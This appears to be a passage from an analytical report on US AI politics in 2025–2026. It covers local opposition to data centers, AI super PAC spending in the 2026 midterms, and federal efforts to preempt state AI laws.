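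### Blocked and delayed projects

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, is the main source of figures on data center projects that local opposition has disrupted. It calls its work objective and nonpartisan. Its weekly updates on the political risks to data center projects are most useful to people who build or finance them.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Developers may have started to avoid hostile towns, so the fall does not necessarily mean that opposition weakened.

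The totals add up the value of projects identified as disrupted in each quarter. They count projects delayed by a few months as well as canceled ones, so not all of the $130 billion is spending that companies have given up. A developer that cannot build in one county may also build in the next. It can be hard to tell what stopped a project, since developers sometimes struggle to get electricity or loans while residents are protesting. The figures are good evidence that opposition had become widespread and costly by early 2026, but they do not show how much less computing power AI companies will have.

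### Moratoriums on building data centers

Many local governments have acted without a public vote. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums on data centers before election day (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). A moratorium typically stops new permits for some months while officials write permanent rules. It is a popular first step because a council can respond to angry residents without rejecting the industry for good.

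State legislatures have been slower to impose bans. Members of both parties introduced statewide moratorium proposals in 14 states in early 2026, by Data Center Watch's count. The closest to passing was a Maine bill to pause projects above 20 megawatts while officials studied their effects on the electricity grid and communities (Governing, *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers*, 2026). According to Data Center Watch, the bill fell one House vote short of making Maine the first state with such a ban. The idea may return, because Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

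Legislators have nevertheless become less eager to attract data centers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) compares bills that Bernard reviewed in 2025 for Tech Policy Press with bills from the 2026 sessions that he tracked for an environmental justice group. About 98 of the 308 bills in the first set (32%) created or increased incentives for data centers, compared with about 54 of 473 (11%) in the second. Both sets count bills introduced rather than laws passed, and introducing a bill takes little effort. But the number of incentive bills fell even as the total grew, which suggests that legislators no longer see tax breaks as an easy way to please voters.

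Texas went further than Maine, though it didn't pass a law. On September 21 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits, according to Stanciuc. His Democratic opponent, who was campaigning for a moratorium, beat him six weeks later. The timing is consistent with Abbott changing course because he feared losing votes, but doesn't prove it.

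Stock and Thornton (2026) found in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* that about two-fifths of the data center capacity planned in the United States was in states that wanted to pause building. Stanciuc cites a similar Goldman Sachs estimate of about 45% in states likely to restrict data centers. States that want a pause may not enact one, and a pause can end with rules that let most projects proceed.

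Citizens can sometimes bypass a reluctant legislature, but this is much harder across a whole state than in one town. Campaigners in Ohio needed 413,487 signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, and missed the July deadline. Montminy reports that they now aim for November 2027. In the meantime, nine Ohio communities passed local versions of the same rule.

### Boycotts

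In early 2026 some people called for boycotts of AI companies over their work for the Pentagon and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. One campaign urged people to cancel ChatGPT.

The number of people who took part is hard to estimate, because anyone can close an account without giving a reason, and someone who promises online to quit may not do it. In NBC polls taken before the campaign spread, the share of registered voters who said they used tools such as ChatGPT rose from 48% in December 2025 to 56% in March 2026. In August, most young adults in Generation Lab's poll had used ChatGPT in the past month. The polls covered different groups, so they can't show whether the boycott reduced use, but ChatGPT remained very popular.

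A boycott of one chatbot may also do little harm to the industry, because many people who leave will switch to a competitor. Anthropic was well placed to gain from anger about military contracts because it had fallen out with the Pentagon over its safeguards. It ranked much higher than OpenAI in the Axios Harris reputation survey in May, which is consistent with such a gain, but there is no evidence that the boycott caused the gap.

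Boycotts are also an indirect way to get regulation. A company losing customers may give up a contract or publish limits on military use, but legislators have little reason to care which chatbot people prefer. Unlike a boycott, which affects only the people who keep it up, a ban on data centers binds every company and resident once a majority has voted for it.

### Organized protest

Most of the organized protest has been about data centers. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reported that the number of opposition groups had doubled to 833, spread over 49 states. Demonstrators gathered in Seattle in October to oppose AI projects, and others protested outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey, against a site planned by the cloud company CoreWeave. The number of groups is a poor measure of how many people belong to them, since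 a group may have only a few members.

Petitions give a better idea of participation. In Wilmington, opponents filed 1,529 signatures in March against the rezoning of land for a $6 billion data center. They needed 1,122, or 35% of the roughly 3,200 people who voted in the last election for governor. The signatures they filed equaled nearly half of that turnout, before officials removed any invalid ones. In the jobs experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 3% of participants signed an online petition. The two are not strictly comparable, because refusing a neighbor at the door is harder than ignoring a link, but a specific threat nearby seems to mobilize people far better than a general argument about AI.

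Collecting enough signatures does not guarantee a vote. In Frederick County, Maryland, the election board accepted 21,029 signatures against a data center zone, and only 15,611 were required. But Maryland is not among the 13 states that Montminy lists as having held data center votes in 2026.

Other activists protest against the development of AI itself. PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns for a halt to training more powerful models and has demonstrated outside AI companies' offices. Its supporters have a harder task than opponents of data centers because local governments can refuse a building permit but have no power to stop a company from training a model.

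### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a man who had a manifesto warning of human extinction. Canary Media reported that someone also fired more than a dozen bullets that month at the home of Ron Gibson, a Democrat on the Indianapolis city council who had supported a data center project, and left a note on his doorstep that read "No Data Centers."

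Fear of AI itself seems to have motivated one of the two attacks, and a local building dispute the other. The attacks are weak evidence about public opinion, because so few people took part. Public hostility may make it easier for a violent person to believe that others will approve, but two incidents are too few to test this.

The attack on Altman had no visible effect on national opinion of AI. Pew's and Quinnipiac's main measures barely changed between the last survey each ran before the attack and the first each ran after it. But so much else happened between those surveys that a small shift in either direction could have gone unnoticed. These measures also don't cover sympathy for Altman or approval of violence, the opinions most likely to have changed.

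The best way to detect an effect would be to find a national survey that was already under way when the attack happened, and compare people who answered in the days before with those who answered in the days after. The comparison works if the two groups are otherwise alike and no other large news story broke that week. It would still capture only the effect in the first few days, when news coverage was heaviest.

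OpenAI's Chris Lehane responded to the attack by criticizing people who warn of catastrophe. But neither the attack nor the shooting in Indianapolis discredited peaceful opponents enough to stop their campaigns against data centers. Monterey Park voted for its ban in June, and 40 of the 41 measures in November also went against data centers. The campaigns might have done even better without the violence.

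There is no good evidence that violence won any concessions either. The White House accord in September followed OpenAI's security failure and Amodei's call for a slowdown, both likelier causes than an attack five months earlier. The local bans came mostly from petitions that residents organized for their own reasons. Fear could still affect officials in ways that are hard to observe. A council member might vote against a data center, or decide not to run again, because of what happened to Gibson.

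## The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, the same day as the local data center votes. Only Congress can pass national laws on AI models or override state laws, so groups with opposing views on those laws spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races. Most of the Republicans these groups supported in close races lost, and many commentators called the result a verdict on AI. Some evidence supports that view, but voters' anger about AI is hard to separate from their anger at prices and at Trump.

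### Two networks with opposite aims

The AI groups copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favor strict regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties. Such a fund can also influence legislators it never attacks, because they know it could target them next.

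The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Other large donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna.

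Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money not go to elections. That condition has limited effect, because paying for the nonprofit's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so neither is simply an ally of one party. The industry also funded both sides of the argument, so any win or loss for "AI money" was a win or loss for only one group of AI investors and executives.

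### How much AI money there was

The largest reported total, $250 million, covers both crypto and AI. Molly White, a writer who runs the tracker Tech Influence Watch, put crypto's share at $170 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). That leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million that Stan takes from the same tracker.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
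| $250 million | All crypto and AI super PACs | White |
| $170 million | Crypto super PACs only | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, general election only | Stan |

Totals above $100 million for AI groups probably include money that the groups raised but did not spend on candidates. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, so it used about $80 million of its original fund. The tracker shows that same amount for all AI groups together, so both figures can be right only if much of Leading the Future's money went to something other than congressional races.

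The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. At least $15 million of that came from Public First, so Leading the Future spent at most about $36 million. Its $10 million for the general election brings its direct spending on these races to at most about $46 million. The other $34 million or so could include running costs, state campaigns and advertisements that name no candidate.

Leading the Future's spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

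All of this was far less than the $600 million or more with which big technology companies supported Republican campaign groups.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which is about two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries.

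Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. His loss is weak evidence that industry money beat regulation, because his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one in the fight over AI, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted AI rules could choose either of the top two candidates, so the result is a poor measure of how many wanted them.

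Leading the Future's campaign against Bores may still make legislators elsewhere more reluctant to sponsor AI bills. But if the threat worked that well, one would expect Lasher to have avoided the subject, and he did not. Bores told The Intercept that the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI." A losing candidate has reason to say so, but his point fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, since an $8 million campaign against the author of a technical state law draws attention to that law.

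We also cannot tell whether the money changed the result, because both networks advertised to the same voters and nobody can observe how the primary would have gone without their spending.

### "Data Center Darline"

Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny. Most of its spending went to safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout."

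Claypool is a critic of the industry, and a super PAC may save money for the next Congress or election. But by then Sam Altman had also said the industry's campaign spending was failing. If the networks held back because their support had become a liability, public hostility had already changed how the industry tried to influence Congress.

South Carolina's Senate race was the main exception. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future supported Darline Graham, the Republican incumbent. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements that called her "Data Center Darline." According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the advertisements presented Graham as a puppet of the president who cared more about promoting his data center than reducing living costs. Andrews won, in one of the biggest surprises of the night.

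Stan puts the AI money behind Graham at $4.8 million, while White puts it at nearly $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). White's figure includes spending on Graham's primary runoff, so even in this race, not all of the money went toward the general election.

The nickname combined complaints about data centers, prices and loyalty to Trump, and the result cannot show which of them changed votes. Democrats also took Republican Senate seats that night in Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 in Kansas. Graham might therefore have lost even without the AI money or the nickname. A better test would compare Andrews's improvement on earlier Democratic results with Democrats' improvement in similar states.

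### Campaign advertising

Many other Democrats used similar messages. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races in which at least one campaign advertised on "tech accountability." Of these, 100 were for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Democrats ran such advertisements in 125 races and Republicans in 28.

Tech Oversight's staff searched captions of television and radio broadcasts from July 1 to October 30 for terms such as "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online." They also searched Meta's and Google's political ad libraries. The method misses streaming television and some stations, so the true number of races could be higher.

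A single advertisement was enough for a race to count. The main search terms did not include "artificial intelligence," so an advertisement about children's safety on social media would qualify even if it never mentioned AI. The count measures how widely campaigns used messages about technology companies, but not how much of their advertising these messages made up. Tech Oversight cites estimates of $60 million for advertisements that mentioned AI or tech accountability.

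The group's report openly urges Democrats to "step on the gas" and argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for the message unless their own tests had shown that it worked. That is a reasonable inference about what campaigns believed in the summer. By the last days before the election, however, operatives in both parties were telling the New York Post that attacks on data centers were performing poorly, and some candidates had begun to talk about other things, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

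Reason also cites an analysis that found Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. This doesn't show that the message failed. Tech Oversight found such ads in 74% of the Republican-held districts that the Democrats' House campaign committee had made its top targets, and Democrats usually do worse there than in safe districts. Reason offers another explanation, that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out.

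Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for Wyoming's open House seat after promising in advertisements to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Democratic Senate primary days after proposing that the state and federal governments pause data center construction. Primaries are useful evidence because all the candidates belong to the same party, so the national swing to the Democrats cannot explain who won. But these are two hand-picked examples, and both men may have won for other reasons.

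Campaigns also attacked opponents for accepting help from AI groups. The AI super PAC Leading the Future spent $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary for North Carolina's 1st District. In the general election, the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against her. One advertisement cited by Tech Oversight criticized her for the super PAC's support. She lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The tactic is consistent with Neff's experiment, in which people viewed candidates more favorably if they refused PAC money.

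### Why a win rate misleads

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which White considered them clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 that White considered competitive.

If s is the share of a group's races that are safe, and w is its win rate in the competitive ones, a group that always backs the favorite in safe races has an overall win rate of:

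s + (1 − s) × w

Of Fairshake's 92 races, 74 were not competitive (s = 0.80), and it won all of them. It also won 10 of the 18 competitive races (w = 0.56), for an overall rate of 91%, close to the one it advertised. It would have won 80% of its races even if it had lost every competitive one, and about 90% if it had picked sides in those 18 by tossing a coin. The advertised rate therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the money changed any results.

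Measuring dollars instead of races helps, but one race can then dominate the total. On the morning after the election, White found that the side with crypto and AI support had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won.

The table below shows what AI groups spent in the decided races on White's list, which focuses on contests that forecasters rated as toss-ups or leaning to one party. The figures exclude the crypto money.

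| Race | AI spending | Republican candidate | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for | Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for | Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for (primary) | Rhett Marques | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for | Susan Collins | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for | Ashley Hinson | Lost |
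| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for | Roger Marshall | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for (primary) | Pete Ricketts | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against | Gabe Evans | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for (primary), $612,000 against | Laurie Buckhout | Lost |

Eight of these nine Republicans lost, whether AI groups supported them, opposed them or did both. Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, paid for the support in Alabama and Nebraska and the opposition in Colorado. Its candidate in Alabama lost, and so did the candidates backed by Leading the Future, which favors light rules. Party predicts the results much better than a candidate's AI backers do, as we would expect if a national swing to the Democrats decided these races.

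### What voters said on election day

The economy and the state of democracy topped voters' concerns in the AP Voter Poll, PBS News reported. In PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), the Associated Press explained the result by saying that most voters were exhausted and exasperated by Trump.

When pollsters asked voters to choose what drove their vote, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent," according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In NBC's October poll, 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country.

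A small group could still have decided close races. If 3% of voters chose a candidate because of data centers, and those voters favored Democrats by 80% to 20% when they would otherwise have split evenly, the issue added 1.8 points to the Democrats' national margin. That is enough to win a few close seats, but probably far too little to explain victories in states like Kansas and South Carolina.

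Data centers looked more important in exit polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community supported Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republicans. Because most people in both parties share this opposition, it cannot explain much about which party they chose.

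The same problem affects results for single states. CBS News (2026) reported that Ohio voters who opposed local data centers supported Brown over the Republican senator Jon Husted. If about three-quarters of Ohio voters opposed local data centers, as in the national exit poll, anyone who won the state comfortably would probably have won most of that group. To judge whether the issue helped Brown, we would need to compare how opponents and supporters of data centers voted in an earlier election.

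NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a survey by Hart Research for Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. That suggests Democrats may be starting to own the issue, which neither party did in September. But Climate Power wanted the issue to matter, and the advantage does not show that people voted for Democrats because of it.

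Voters considered AI a low priority but still favored action against AI companies. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills. Democrats who won because of prices or Trump may therefore have public support for AI rules, but voters are unlikely to punish them for failing to pass any.

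### The claim that 56% of voters cited AI

Three days after the election, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published a post, *Tech Insider* (2026), repeating the website Tech Insider's headline that 56% had cited AI in their vote. The headline does not include the pollster's name or the question asked.

The figure probably comes from the exit-poll question behind CBS's report. According to Reason, more than half of voters in the exit polls rated AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their decision. Nobody has confirmed the link or published the question's exact wording alongside the claim. If this is the source, Tech Insider changed the finding's meaning by replacing "AI data centers" with "AI" in its headline, because voters worried about data centers raising their electricity bills would be counted as citing AI.

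"Cited" also wrongly suggests that voters raised the subject themselves; the pollsters asked them how much it had counted. People can call several things a major factor, so 56% is compatible with Cygnal's 1%. The exit poll shows that most voters said data centers mattered to them, but not that a majority would have voted differently if the candidates had agreed about them.

### The dispute over what the result meant

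Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped decide key races. PBS News (2026) noted in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard-line positions against data centers. All three states have attracted many such projects. In Texas, however, the defeated governor had also turned against data centers in September, when he told the state's regulator to halt permits for them, so the candidates there differed less on the issue than their parties suggest.

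Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. Whether this suggests that supporting AI hurt them depends on how many of the Republicans who won equally close races were also boosters. If 80% of all Republicans in close races were boosters, we would expect about 12 of any 15 losers to be boosters even if their AI records had no effect on the results. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on support for data centers and Democrats 1.97, so an election that went badly for Republicans was bound to remove mostly members who favored data centers.

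Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, concluded that voters had punished Trump's party for supporting them. It argued that opposition to data centers overlaps with concern about the cost of living, the top issue in NBC's poll, because people dislike data centers mainly for raising electricity prices. This is the most plausible argument that AI affected the election. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told Newsweek's webinar that the voters he heard from weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing, but felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control." If he is right, AI added to a broader discontent, and polls that treat it as a separate issue won't measure its full effect.

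Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," Stan reported. That fairly describes the South Carolina race, but Public First's own largest investment, in Bores, had also failed. The statement describes the political climate better than it describes the effect of the group's spending.

Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment before the election. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) reports that technology insiders were convinced the results were not a rejection of big technology companies or data centers. The polls on voters' priorities partly support them. Leading the Future can also point to Bores's defeat and to the many candidates it supported in safe seats, who will vote on AI bills whether or not its money helped them win. It has just over $20 million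 left, which it can use to threaten legislators again before the next election.

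## Congress, the White House and the attempt to override state AI laws

Between May 2025 and early December 2026, the Trump administration and much of the AI industry tried several times to stop states from enforcing AI laws, but Congress passed none of the proposals to do so. Congress also passed no law requiring AI companies to test their most capable models, although large majorities of Americans wanted one.

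A case history can help explain both outcomes by taking the decisions in order and asking, at each step, what we would expect to see if a particular cause had decided the result. Politicians' stated reasons are useful but weak evidence, because politicians tend to give whichever reason sounds best. Actions such as changing sides, or giving up part of a proposal to save the rest, are stronger evidence.

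| Possible cause | What we should see if it decided the outcome |
|---|---|
| Voters' anger | Legislators change sides as an election approaches, starting with those in close races |
| Governors' defense of state power | Governors resist a federal override even when their own party proposes it |
| Industry lobbying | The provisions that the largest companies want most become law |
| Competition with China | Light rules for American companies, and tight limits on selling AI chips to China |
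| Party control | Bills advance when the majority changes hands, even if opinion stays the same |

### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

The House passed Trump's budget bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska’s Pillen among 17 Republican governors to oppose congressional AI moratorium* (2025). The bill was mostly about taxes and spending, but one clause would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the clause was in it, MeriTalk reported. The clause's passage through the House was quiet politics in Culpepper's sense, since even a member who strongly objected to the clause had missed it.

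Supporters of overriding state AI laws argued that fifty sets of rules would weaken American companies against Chinese ones. State legislators replied in a letter, quoted by StateScoop, that they "regularly hear from constituents" about online harms and the effects of AI.

The Senate was considering the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that are not mainly about the budget, so Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal money. On June 27 the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, allowed this as long as the condition applied only to $500 million in AI grants, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). *US States Can (And Will) Continue To Regulate Artificial Intelligence… for Now*, by the law firm Taft, described the last version as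 a five-year condition on broadband funding.

That same day, 17 Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders to remove the clause. They praised the rest of the bill but wrote that this part "threatens to undo all the work states have done" to protect people from the misuse of AI. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led the effort, celebrated the Senate vote as a win for state leaders and said that states could now protect children from "completely unregulated AI," according to her office. Her support for state power is hard to separate from her concern for children, because she needs that power to protect them through state law.

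On June 30 Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, seemed to have reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, another Republican. By the end of the day Blackburn, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins were leading an amendment to remove the clause. The Senate approved it 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Taft attributed the deal's collapse to concerns that its language was too broad.

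The margin may overstate opposition in the Senate. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and Democrats were united against the moratorium, so four Republican defections were enough to give its opponents 51 votes. After that, other Republicans had little reason to vote for a losing clause that their own governors disliked. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) also attributes the outcome to a handful of Republicans, who argued that the moratorium would spread deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights.

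Industry lobbying did not decide this vote. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) also lists Sam Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril as supporters.

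Voters' anger did not directly decide the outcome either. The next congressional elections were 16 months away, and few voters named AI as a priority. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, emphasize pressure from the states, which fits the evidence better. Public opinion probably helped by making a vote to remove the clause easier to defend at home. Senators could describe that vote as protecting children, while anyone who voted to keep the clause had to explain a favor to technology companies. Blackburn had an extra reason to care about both voters and state power, since she announced a run for governor five weeks later.

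### The defense bill and the executive order

Cruz tried again in September 2025 with a "light-touch" framework and a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products with relief from some rules. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) noted that his approach could also override state rules. At Trump's urging, Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year, so a disputed clause can sometimes become law as part of it.

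Republicans dropped the measure to block state AI laws from the defense bill in December. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in." *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites an estimate that the two sides were in a $150 million lobbying fight. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading group on the states' side, received money from donors concerned about AI safety. Preemption therefore lost to funded lobbying as well as public opinion.

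Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. The order put pressure on states but left their laws in force, because overriding a state law requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

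The order also called for White House advisers to draft a preemption bill that left state child-safety laws alone. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 would also let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and still decide where data centers could go. But it would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

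These exceptions are some of the best evidence that public opinion affected federal policy. Within ten months, supporters of preemption had dropped their demand to override nearly all state AI laws. They gave up on overriding laws about children, fraud and data centers, which was hardest to defend in public, but still sought to override state rules for building advanced models, an issue few voters follow. Culpepper's theory predicts this pattern, although the governors' objections could have produced the same exceptions.

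### A bipartisan bill and a voluntary review

In the spring of 2026, Congress was debating whether AI companies could police themselves, after Anthropic withheld a new model from the public because it considered the model too dangerous. Trump and Cruz were content with self-policing, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Josh Hawley wanted the government to track national security risks, but called his bill "pretty modest." Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, doubted that every AI company would have timed a release as responsibly. He said preempting state laws made sense in the long run, under certain conditions.

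On June 4 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a bargain along those lines. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but recommended against passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

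Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced part of it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with six sponsors, three from each party (Representative Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI, had criticized the draft, but she praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases.

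Critics had thus changed a federal bill in seven weeks. They were mostly organized groups and other legislators, not angry voters. But Tech Oversight had polled both sponsors' districts on preemption in May, and the sponsors knew opponents could use such results against them. The Hugging Face break-in did not prompt the first draft, which came a month earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the draft just after a safety bill in Illinois and a White House order on AI security. This timing suggests that Congress was partly reacting to other governments.

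Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration had responded unpredictably to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and had not explained how it judged their risks (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The government can still pressure a company under voluntary review, but without a law the company cannot easily tell what the government may demand.

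### The companies ask for a slowdown

In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a letter asking the government to work out ways to pace AI development. In mid-September Dario Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down, and asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Two days later Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails," but he accused "negative forces" of raising dangers that he said would not happen, and said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

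Trump did not change his policy when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI jointly asked him to restrain AI companies. The industry was divided, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg playing down fears of runaway AI, and Trump sided with the executives who already agreed with him. The episode suggests that companies have more influence on Trump when they ask to be left alone than when they ask to be restrained.

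On September 29 Trump had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the heads of Google and Microsoft. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" AI. He left the lunch with the voluntary accord and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, 2026). Trump also said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. Those agencies can investigate crimes, but they do not check whether a model is safe before a company releases it. Outside the White House, Alex Karp of Palantir warned that the public would not accept separate rules for the technology industry (The News International, *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify*, 2026).

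Trump was more responsive on data centers. He was evidently aware of public hostility, but he offered promises of payments rather than a law. He said the executives had agreed to reduce local opposition by giving more money to schools or lowering energy costs, and predicted that data centers would become "very popular."

Trump's main stated reason for resisting a slowdown was competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a pause or heavy regulation for that reason, though he accepted a need for transparency and oversight, according to 정's *트럼프, AI 수장들과 회동⋯'속도조절론' 머리 맞댄다* (2026). Before the lunch, Trump had said the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House*, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the American and Chinese governments had agreed on a channel for handling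 AI incidents, but Trump saw no reason to cooperate much further while America was ahead.

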